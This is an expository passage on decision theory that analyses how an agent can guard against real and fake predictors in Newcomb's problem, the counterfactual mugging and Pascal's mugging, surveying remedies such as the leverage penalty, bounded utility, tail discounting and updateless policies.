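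With two provers, a verifier can check far more. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP*=RE*, considered provers who can't communicate but share entangled particles, whose measurements agree in ways that ordinary objects can't reproduce. They proved that two such provers can convince a verifier with modest computing power that a given program will eventually stop, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. The provers can almost certainly pass the test if the program stops, but they have at most a 50% chance if it never does, and the verifier can repeat the test to reduce that chance. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) derives the theorem again.

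No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so this is a lot for a weak verifier to learn from provers it doesn't trust. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes the provers as showing "whether or not" a program halts, but the theorem only lets them prove that it does. The provers can plan together for as long as they like beforehand, but the agent must keep them from communicating once the questions begin.

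### Why forecasts of behavior are different

An interactive proof works because the agent already knows the right answer to each test question. It tossed the coin, so it knows which graph it started with. The agent can't test a forecast of what a player will choose tomorrow this way, because neither it nor any other checker knows the answer yet.

The test questions about graphs are also logically tied to the claim that the graphs differ. If the graphs are the same, no strategy for answering can do better than guessing. In forecasting tests, by contrast, Sandroni proved that ignorant forecasters can often find a strategy that passes. Predictions about 100 other players are not logically tied to a prediction about the agent.

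An oracle that passes mathematical tests may have enough computing power to simulate a person, so the agent should be somewhat more willing to believe that the oracle can predict people. The oracle would still need an accurate description of the person. If the agent is a program, its output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an oracle could in principle prove what the agent will choose. But the agent could not use such a proof to check the forecast before choosing, because it might then do the opposite.

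### The long con

A stranger that passes every test and really can predict the agent may still be planning to cheat. For example, it might offer 100 rounds of the counterfactual mugging at a hundredth of the usual stakes, asking for $1 on tails and paying $100 on heads. It keeps its word each time, and an agent that always pays makes about $4,950. The stranger then asks for $10,000, claiming that another coin, for much higher stakes, has come up tails, when there was no such coin. The agent pays, and the stranger disappears with a profit of about $5,050.

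More tests of the same kind would not have helped. A predictor that intends to cheat later behaves exactly like an honest one until then, so the likelihood ratio for each test is 1. If one in ten able predictors plans to cheat, then so does one in ten of those that pass. The agent can make this plan less attractive by testing at full stakes or by hiding which games are tests, but the predictor can still wait for a larger prize.

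The agent is better protected if a third party holds the money. In Newcomb's problem, the stranger could deposit the million before the game, with instructions to pay it to a player who takes one box if the sealed forecast said "one box". The counterfactual mugging is harder to secure, because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The agent would need proof that the stranger had deposited $10,000 before the toss, with binding instructions to pay on heads if the forecast was favorable. It would also need someone other than the stranger to have tossed the coin. Even then, the agent has to trust whoever holds the money, and the larger the deposit, the bigger the bribe the stranger can afford to offer that person.

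## How sure must the agent be before it acts on the claim?

Good precautions reduce an agent's doubts about a stranger but seldom remove them, so the agent usually has to choose while still unsure. It can think the stranger is probably a fraud and still be right to take only box B. People likewise insure their houses without expecting a fire, because a fire would cost them far more than the premium.

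### The break-even accuracy

Suppose the stranger's forecast is right with probability *R*, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT compares:

- box B alone: *R* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000

These are equal when *R* is 50.05%, so EDT takes one box if the predictor is even slightly more accurate than that.

A suspicious agent may find it easier to think about how the box works. Let *g* be the probability that box B tracks the agent's choice, which means that it is full if the agent takes it alone and empty if the agent takes both. Otherwise the contents have nothing to do with the choice, and the box is full with some probability *q*:

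- box B alone: *g* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *g*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *g*) × *q* × $1,000,000

The terms containing *q* cancel, so EDT takes one box once *g* exceeds 0.1%. If a box that doesn't track the choice is full half the time, a *g* of 0.1% gives an accuracy of 50.05%, so the two thresholds agree.

The agent has to estimate *g* using everything it knows about itself, because a predictor that only repeats what the agent already knows isn't tracking anything else. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) imagines a predictor that has all the agent's data and some extra data. The predictor calculates the probability that the agent will take one box, then fills box B with that probability. Hoang proves that the agent should take both boxes if the extra data don't help to predict the choice, and only box B if they make the predictor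 nearly omniscient.

With Newcomb's payoffs, even slightly informative extra data can make one-boxing the better choice. In Hoang's model, if the agent gives itself a 50% chance of taking one box, the extra data only have to shift that estimate by about 1.6 percentage points, up or down with equal probability.

### Why a suspicious causalist might take one box

A CDT agent normally takes both boxes because it thinks its choice can't affect what is in box B. But a conjuror who moves the money after the choice makes that belief false. If *c* is the agent's probability that the box is rigged this way, the agent compares the same two sums as before, with *c* in place of *g*. So a CDT agent should also take one box once *c* exceeds 0.1%.

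The agent needs surprisingly little confidence in the claim before acting on it. In the earlier calculation with three explanations, 20 correct forecasts left the agent 99.8% sure that the stranger was using some trick. Many tricks don't involve the box. For example, the earlier players might be the stranger's friends. But if even one trick in 1,000 is a rigged box with a real million in it, CDT recommends taking only box B. An EDT agent can also count the small chance that the stranger is a real predictor, so about one trick in 5,000 is enough. A CDT agent can therefore have a better reason to take only box B when it is almost certain that the stranger is a fraud than when it trusts the stranger completely.

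The money does have to be real, because an agent that thinks the fraud would leave box B empty has no reason to give up the $1,000 in box A. Reliable evidence that earlier players left with a million would therefore make a big difference, even if it didn't show how the stranger chose whom to pay.

The philosopher Phyllis McKay raised the possibility of cheating in 2004. As Neal recounts, McKay wondered whether someone facing an apparently perfect predictor might have reason to think that their choice influences what the predictor seems to have already done. Causation backwards in time would explain this influence, but McKay decided that it created too many new problems and considered cheating as an explanation instead.

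Causalists can reply that Newcomb's problem rules out cheating by stipulation. Neal's own statement of it says that nobody can change the contents of the boxes later, and that players ignore the possibility that they have misunderstood the setup. This defends CDT well as a theory, but an agent that meets a stranger can't stipulate that the stranger is honest. The agent should be at least 99.9% sure that the box isn't rigged to pay one-boxers before it takes both boxes, as CDT usually advises.

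Causalists may also have reason to take one box in some cases that don't involve cheating. In *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, Pruss (2010) suspects that two-boxing isn't a significant cost of causal decision theory (CDT), and separates cases in which the prediction depends on the choice from cases in which it doesn't. The usual argument for taking both boxes covers only the second kind. Neal considers a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, players can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated player's choice causes the contents of the real box, so Neal thinks CDT recommends one-boxing here. He still recommends two-boxing against a moderately accurate predictor that relies on statistics.

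A CDT agent can be unable to settle on a choice if its guess about how the box works depends on what it expects to choose. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) describes a predictor that settles the contents of box B before the player's choice about half the time, and after seeing that choice the other half. A second, equally reliable predictor announces that the contents are already settled if the player will take only box B, and still open if the player will take both boxes. A CDT agent that expects to take both should switch to taking only box B, because its choice will determine the contents. But once it expects to take only box B, it should switch back. An impostor who rigs the box only for players who seem likely to take both would create the same difficulty.

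### Price and Liu's dilemma for causalists

McKay's suggestion works because everyone agrees that a trapdoor is a cause. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, try to show that causalists are in trouble even without a trapdoor. They start with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which you say "Click!" before opening each envelope and it never turns out to contain a bill. This goes on for months, and you can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to carry on saying "Click!", even though someone sealed the envelope the day before.

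Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying it. CDT seems to recommend saving the tuppence, since the contents of the envelope are already fixed. But if saying "Click!" somehow *causes* the envelope not to contain a bill, CDT recommends paying. A causalist therefore needs to say what counts as a cause, and Price and Liu argue that both ways of doing so lead to trouble:

- The causalist can define causation without mentioning rational choice, for instance by insisting that causes never come after their effects. The causalist then has to explain why an agent should care about causation in that sense, when people who ignore it reliably end up richer.
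- The causalist can define a cause as something it would be rational to do in order to get the effect. In that case, CDT can't settle whether one-boxing is rational, because we would have to know the answer already to know what causes what.

One reply is that if you had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill and you would be tuppence richer. Price and Liu answer that this claim is also in dispute, because a one-boxer can say, "If I had taken both boxes, the predictor would have left box B empty."

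Causalists can also point out that acting on a correlation is often foolish. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would then be a pointless sacrifice. Price and Liu agree, but they note that people who gave it up to avoid cancer would get cancer just as often as before, so they would be no better off. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, both sides accept that one-boxers leave with more money.

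Price and Liu compare two-boxers to someone who sees in a reliable crystal ball that a coin will land tails and still accepts an even bet on heads because the coin is fair. A determined causalist could reply that the gambler can't influence what the crystal ball shows, but people disagree about whether two-boxers can influence the box. So the dilemma probably won't convert many causalists, but it makes it harder for them to be 99.9% sure that their choice has no relevant effect on the box.

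The smoking example is perhaps more useful than the dilemma for an agent that suspects a con. It gives the agent a question to investigate, which is whether people who take one box *in order to get the million* actually find it there. They won't always find it if the stranger only sorts players into groups. Dummett's example also depends on a thorough search for ordinary explanations. Before anyone pays to say "Click!", they should find out whether somebody else in the house has been removing the bills.

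### Comparing the loss with the gain

The same reasoning gives a rule for other offers. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *G* what the agent gains by acting on a true claim, and *L* what it loses by acting on a false one. Acting on the claim is better when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

The odds that the claim is true must be greater than the loss divided by the gain. In Newcomb's problem, the agent forgoes $1,000 if the claim is false and gains $999,000 if it is true, so the odds must be better than 1 to 999, which is a probability above 0.1%.

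Now suppose a stranger charges the agent $100 to open a sealed box, which supposedly contains $10,000 if the stranger predicted that the agent would pay. The agent loses $100 if the box is empty and gains $9,900 if it isn't, so paying is worthwhile only if the probability that the box contains the money is above 1%.

The second offer requires ten times as much confidence, and it should probably inspire much less. The $1,000 in box A belonged to the stranger, so an impostor who offers Newcomb's boxes can do no better than get it back, and loses it to everyone who takes both. An impostor who charges $100 profits from every victim, which gives con artists a reason to make this offer and not the other. (The counterfactual mugging also asks for money, but only after the coin has ruled out the reward, so the rule doesn't directly apply.)

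The rule treats the gain as known, but an impostor can promise any prize. If the stranger says the sealed box holds $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.01%. The agent should therefore reconsider how likely the claim is whenever the stranger promises a larger prize.

### When to test first

A test is only worth paying for if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose a perfect test exists. An agent that would otherwise have refused now catches the true claims it would have missed, which is worth *p* × *G* on average. An agent that would otherwise have accepted now avoids the false ones, which is worth (1 − *p*) × *L*. The most it should pay for the test is whichever of these is smaller:

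| Probability that the claim is true | Most a perfect test is worth in Newcomb's problem | Most a perfect test is worth for the $100 box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $999 | $10 |
| 1% | $990 | $99 |
| 10% | $900 | $90 |
| 50% | $500 | $50 |
| 99% | $10 | $1 |

Tests are most valuable close to the threshold, where the agent is least sure what to do. In Newcomb's problem, even a perfect test is worth at most $999. A full trial with recruited players, a public register and someone to guard the boxes would surely cost more than that, so an agent that expects to play only once shouldn't run one. It might still spend ten minutes looking for a trapdoor. An agent that expects many such offers can spread the cost of a trial over all of them.

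Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that box B tracks its choice, and it can run a test that catches every fake but wrongly fails 5% of genuine predictors. If the stranger fails, the probability drops to about 0.55%. That is still above the 0.1% threshold, so the agent should take one box whatever the result and might as well skip the test. If it had started at 1%, a failure would lower the probability to about 0.05%, which is below the threshold, and the test would be worth up to about $490.

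Delay can be expensive too. At 10% confidence, the agent expects about $100,000 from taking box B. A 1% chance that the stranger gets impatient and leaves would cost it about $1,000, more than a perfect test could save. Impostors exploit the fear of losing an offer, which is why "this offer ends today" is such a common sales technique. The agent can treat unexplained urgency as evidence of a con.

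### Offers that exploit disbelief

An agent that never believed in predictors would be safe from people who charge for fake predictions, but it could still lose money to a real predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes that cost $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't choose, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A chosen box therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so a buyer who buys a box loses $0.25 on average.

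A buyer who thinks the seller is guessing between the two boxes will expect the chosen box to contain $3 half the time, for an average profit of $0.50. An EDT agent walks away only if it thinks the seller's predictions are more than two-thirds accurate. Believing in the predictor therefore protects the agent here. An agent that demands strong proof first will pay for a box, since the seller has no reason to supply that proof.

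A CDT agent buys a box even if it fully accepts the 75% figure:

1. The seller can predict at most one purchase, so at least one of the boxes must contain money.
2. The probabilities that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 100%, and one of them must be at least 50%.
3. CDT holds these probabilities fixed while it considers what to buy, so the better box seems to be worth at least $1.50.
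4. The agent pays $1 for it. Once it has chosen, it realises that the seller probably foresaw the choice and left that box empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an offer that makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent knows it will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers, but it knows on Monday that it wouldn't refuse the second.

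The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent then expects to gain about a cent, but on average it loses about a cent to her. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which suggests that many people are predictable enough.

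The most practical reply for a causalist is to toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, the buyer gets $3 half the time and makes a profit on average. But standard CDT never requires an agent to randomise, and a seller who sees the buyer take out a coin could leave both boxes empty. A program without a source of randomness can't use this defence against someone who has its code. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the agent instead consider several estimates of what is in the boxes and judge each purchase by the worst of them. It would then decline to buy, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

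Ordinary suspicion also helps. Suppose a CDT agent gives the better box a 50% chance of containing $3 if the sale is honest. It should refuse to buy if it thinks the chance that the seller will secretly empty whichever box it picks is more than one in three. The agent needs much less suspicion than that to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but that much is reasonable toward a stranger selling boxes that may contain money. An impostor with no ability to predict could run the same sale by leaving both boxes empty.

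Hoang gives a more general example of how a predictor can exploit an agent's uncertainty about itself. Omega works out the probability the agent assigns to choosing each of ten boxes, then puts a prize in the first box with a probability of 10% or less. The agent must therefore expect to miss the prize at least 90% of the time. The agent can work out where the prize is, but if that made it confident of choosing that box, Omega would have put the prize in a different one.

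### Steering an agent by announcing a prediction

Omega usually keeps its forecast secret. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a predictor can control an agent by choosing which prediction to reveal. Imagine a predictor that wants $100 and offers nothing in return. It can announce "you will pay" or "you will refuse", and the result depends on how the agent responds to each:

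| Response to "you will pay" | Response to "you will refuse" | Announcements that would come true | What the predictor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Refuses | Both | Announce "you will pay" and collect $100 |
| Pays | Pays | Only "you will pay" | Collect $100 with either announcement |
| Refuses | Pays | Neither | Collect $100 by making a false prediction |
| Refuses | Refuses | Only "you will refuse" | Collect nothing |

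An agent that follows every prediction about its own actions loses $100 to a predictor that has told it nothing false. An impostor could also use such an agent to add to its record of correct predictions, because the agent would do whatever the impostor predicted.

An agent is safe from both real and fake predictors only if it refuses to pay whether it is told "you will pay" or "you will refuse". Demski and Garrabrant note that an accurate predictor can't announce its forecast to an agent that always does the opposite. But an impostor who doesn't mind being wrong can tell that agent "you will refuse" and take the money.

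An agent might pay just because a predictor said it would, if it is completely certain the predictor is right. That certainty gives refusing a probability of zero, and for an act with zero probability, EDT's formula divides zero by zero. The agent then has no way to work out that refusing would save it $100.

An agent that leaves a little room for doubt can still misjudge the action it doesn't expect to take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will turn left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Turning right looks dangerous to this agent because a damaged agent would probably do other harmful things too. An agent that trusts a predictor's announcement could make the same mistake about refusing to pay. The agent is safer if it decides how to respond to each possible announcement before hearing any.

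## What if the claimed stakes grow faster than the doubt?

The larger the prize a stranger promises, the less confident the agent needs to be before paying. An impostor can promise any amount because it never has to hand over the money, as a real predictor would. If the agent's doubt doesn't keep pace with the promised prize, the impostor can always name one large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

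### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the agent refuses. Each extra arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The agent may think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by any ordinary tiny probability still gives an unimaginable number of expected deaths.

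Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal defends himself well at first. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with ten times the money, but he still refuses an offer of 2,000 times, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he would deliver on *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, and only then does the mugger name the prize:

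- price: 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal
- promise: 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days
- expected gain: 10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can't find a flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet. His mistake seems to be settling on a probability before he heard the promise. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal had already lowered his estimate once, when the promise rose to 20,000 livres, and that the mugger didn't object.

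*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that an agent could deal with Yudkowsky's mugger by committing itself to ignore all threats. That policy wouldn't help against Bostrom's mugger or a fake predictor with two boxes, because both make offers instead of threats.

### How fast must the doubt grow?

Let *p*(*N*) be the probability that a stranger who promises *N* will deliver it, and let *c* be the price. Paying looks worthwhile when *p*(*N*) × *N* is greater than *c*. Suppose the price is $100 and the agent gives a promise of $10,000 a 0.1% chance of being kept. The promise is worth $10 on average, so the agent refuses. The table shows the average value of larger promises, depending on how quickly the probability falls as the promises grow.

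| Promise | Probability stays at 0.1% | Falls in proportion to 1/√*N* | Falls in proportion to 1/*N* | Falls in proportion to 1/*N*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $0.10 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10 | $0.001 |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100,000 | $10 | almost nothing |

Only the last two columns are safe, because the probability has to fall at least as fast as 1/*N*. In the 1/√*N* column, the agent becomes more suspicious as the promise grows, but too slowly, so the impostor can succeed by naming a larger figure.

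An agent can't apply one fixed standard of evidence to every offer if the person making the offer sets the stakes. Twenty correct forecasts might justify risking $100 on a promise of $10,000. They would be much weaker evidence for a promise of $1 trillion, because skill at forecasting doesn't show that the forecaster has the money.

When the prize is money, ordinary knowledge may be enough to make the probability fall this fast. Suppose that each time the prize becomes ten times larger, people who could pay it become 20 times rarer, while liars remain as common as before. The expected value of the promise then roughly halves at each step. To avoid this, an impostor has to promise something other than money, which is why Pascal's mugger claims to have magical powers.

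The usual formal version of Occam's razor doesn't stop the mugger. It halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. This may be enough against a promise to save 10^100 lives. As Yudkowsky explains in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a complexity of 332 bits would cancel out that number, and a full description of a being who runs our universe as a simulation could easily take more. But cancelling out a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, would take more than 10^100 bits, and the mugger can name that number in one word.

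Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's figure of 10^18 is too small to show the real difficulty, since he would readily put the probability that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18. With much larger numbers, the problem arises even without a mugger. The stakes the agent can imagine grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum that should give an action's expected value does not converge. The agent also can't assume that equal and opposite possibilities cancel out, because with stakes this large even a tiny imbalance would dominate.

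Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates explicit probabilities in this way. A person would laugh at the mugger, but a program won't reject a result as absurd unless somebody has programmed it to.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a remedy in an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*. If the fate of *N* people depends on one of them, a randomly chosen member of the group has about a 1 in *N* chance of being that person. An agent should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/*N* to having that much influence before it looks at any evidence. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It makes doubt grow as fast as the promise, and the argument for it doesn't depend on wanting to keep the five dollars.

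The penalty still allows an agent to believe the stakes are very large. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, all depending on the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

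If the mugger claims that a googolplex of lives are at stake, however, no evidence can convince the agent. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger answers the agent's doubts by tearing a blazing hole in the sky. The agent would still need evidence a googolplex times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. No experience can be that strong, because the chance that the agent's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. Later, a colleague shows the agent some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. The agent has to reject them because they also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

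The penalty works better as a guide to action than to belief. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Seeing it raises the probability that he can save *N* people from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*. Paying him then saves a billion lives on average, whatever *N* is, so the agent pays the five dollars while remaining practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever.

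This approach is very attractive for an agent worried about impostors because only the evidence matters, however large the promise. But the agent has to consider every way a trickster could have produced that evidence. If a good illusionist could have faked the hole in the sky, seeing it favors the claim by far less than a billion to one.

A penalty of exactly 1/*N* is also too weak by itself. Even with no evidence, the mugger's offer would still save an expected one life for five dollars, so the agent should accept it. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent haggles and pays a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. He therefore adds the complexity penalty to the leverage penalty, which should also make the expected values converge. He still described the problem as wide open.

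Yudkowsky says that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and listen carefully, but he wouldn't do so if someone merely asked him to *imagine* it opening. This is a sound rule for dealing with con artists, who might otherwise argue that anyone who could ever believe them must already give their story a substantial probability.

The penalty also needs adjusting to help Bostrom's Pascal, since the mugger offers him a longer life instead of other people's lives. Counting days might work, because if he were going to live for 10^18 days, he would meet the mugger on only one of them.

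### Limiting how much anything can be worth

Another defence restores a fixed threshold by putting an upper limit on value. If nothing can be worth more to the agent than a million times its wallet, the agent can refuse any offer that has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being true, whatever the prize.

For a person choosing prizes for themselves, such a limit is fairly plausible, because a second trillion dollars would make little difference to most people. It is harder to defend for an agent that acts on behalf of others. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare two gambles on a fair coin:

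| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years is already close to the limit, the other 10^80 years add almost nothing, and the agent chooses A to avoid a 50% chance of one extra second of misery. This choice involves no tiny probabilities, so we can't blame the result on our poor intuitions about very unlikely events.

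A limit on total value also makes an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. If remote galaxies were full of happy people long ago, the world may already be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly count as an improvement. The limit can even lead the agent to favor unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is near the limit and further benefits are worth almost nothing. So the agent may prefer an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true over one that gives everyone alive a similar benefit if it is false.

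The agent also needs a lower limit, or a mugger who makes threats can still control it. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit less plausible than an upper one, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. An agent that ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 can dismiss Pascal's mugger immediately, but it has to decide what counts as a single possibility. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and an agent that considered them separately would ignore them all.

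A swindler could also exploit this agent by splitting a large risk into small ones. The swindler could pay it a cent apiece to accept 1,000 separate risks of ruin, each 1 in 200,000. The agent would ignore every one of them, although together they amount to about a 1 in 200 chance of ruin.

Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, called tail discounting. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends except to break ties. This solves the problem of dividing up outcomes, but the cut-off still produces strange results. If a chance of creating 10^80 lives falls just below the cut-off, it counts as no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the cut-off, of creating a single life.

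Above the cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the agent has no protection, because a large enough prize makes any chance worth taking. In the earlier example with three explanations, 16 correct forecasts raised the probability of a genuine predictor to 0.084%, which is 84 times this cut-off. An impostor who can fake 16 correct forecasts could then persuade the agent by promising a large enough prize.

Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that an agent may ignore outlandish possibilities, but not merely improbable ones. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that the agent hardly believes. Suppose one man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, and a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Each asks for pocket change, and Kaczmarek would pay only the warlord.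 Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, whereas magic would force us to abandon that understanding.

This is probably the most natural account of why people laugh at the mugger. It also defeats anyone who keeps raising the prize, because they must eventually promise something outlandish. Kaczmarek concedes that it doesn't stop ordinary lies, since the warlord might throw the medicine into the sea whatever the weather. It also brings back a cut-off, because the agent has to decide how little it must believe a model before ignoring it. People who dismissed meteorites as folklore could have appealed to the same principle, and an agent that has never met a predictor might use it to dismiss a real Omega.

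### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem with these defences is quite general. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years and is only 0.1% less likely to work, and then he repeats the offer.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
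|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- It is *timid*: in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
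- It is *reckless*: it would give up any sure gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
- It is *non-transitive*: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of such drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure gain at the start, so the theory is reckless.

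An agent that wants to resist Pascal's mugger through its values alone must therefore be timid or non-transitive. Non-transitive preferences are risky around con artists. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each exchange until it is back to holding what it started with. The leverage penalty instead changes what the agent believes about the mugger, so it wouldn't help with the devil's trades, where the probabilities are given.

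### Should the agent accept long shots?

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for the reckless option. According to Wilkinson, an agent that refuses long shots on principle must turn down some very attractive trades, and tiny differences in probability can change its judgments to an absurd degree. Its choices will also depend on remote events that it can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems, but recklessness has serious problems too, and some of them make an agent easier to cheat.

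One problem is what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If an agent would trade a sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize, it should surely also trade it for the same chance of an infinite one. An impostor then doesn't need to invent a huge finite prize and can promise eternal life instead. That promise outweighs every finite good unless the agent dogmatically gives it a probability of exactly zero.

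A con artist could also use the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless agent that maximises expected value prefers a ticket to any prize the gamble can actually pay. The agent would trade whatever it wins for another ticket, and the con artist could keep selling it new ones.

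An agent that is unsure whether recklessness is correct may still be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that treats doubt about values like any other doubt, and so maximises a weighted sum of the values assigned by the theories it finds possible. If one of those theories puts no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, and the agent is reckless however small that theory's weight.

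In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) looks for a middle position. He points out that real decisions seldom offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize and otherwise nothing. A voter, for example, might slightly raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50%. Rules against long shots can miss such cases. An agent that uses tail discounting would ignore a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a vast and happy future, but it would not ignore a claim that five dollars will raise the chance of that future from 50% by one in a quadrillion.

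A mugger can exploit this gap without mentioning magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger sits in a pub and asks for a pint. His argument relies on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and a tiny chance that buying the drink will affect it.

Tarsney proves that any rule that forbids giving in to every such offer must violate one of three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. He suggests that people who dislike long shots should leave some preferences incomplete, so that reason requires them neither to accept these offers nor to refuse them. Pascal could then either keep his wallet or hand it over without being irrational.

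The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives Beckstead and Thomas a simpler answer in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can put it aside, as they did for most of history. That seems a good reason for a person to walk away from the mugger. But a program's designers would have to specify how large a prize must be before the program stops using decision theory, and this limit protects the program only if it would also refuse an impostor who promised slightly less.

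## Can an agent that fixes its policy in advance be cheated?

A program that sets decision theory aside when a prize is too large is following a rule its designers wrote before anyone made it an offer. Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes every choice in roughly that way, by following a policy fixed in advance. An agent that uses UDT is therefore the natural target for anyone who fakes the counterfactual mugging by announcing that a coin has landed tails and asking for $100. Whether the agent loses money depends on the prior probabilities it assigns to real predictors, impostors and some much stranger beings it will never meet.

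### Why an updating agent refuses

CDT and EDT agents act on what they have learned, including the result of the toss. Once the coin has landed tails, paying would lose them $100 and gain them nothing, so they refuse without having to decide whether the stranger is genuine. But refusing costs them $4,950 on average for each real Omega they deal with.

An updating agent can lose this protection if it binds itself in advance to pay. *Counterfactual Mugging* mentions that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they ever refused Omega. An updating agent might sign if it thought real predictors were common enough. It would then have a reason to pay fakes too, unless the contract included a way to tell them from real predictors.

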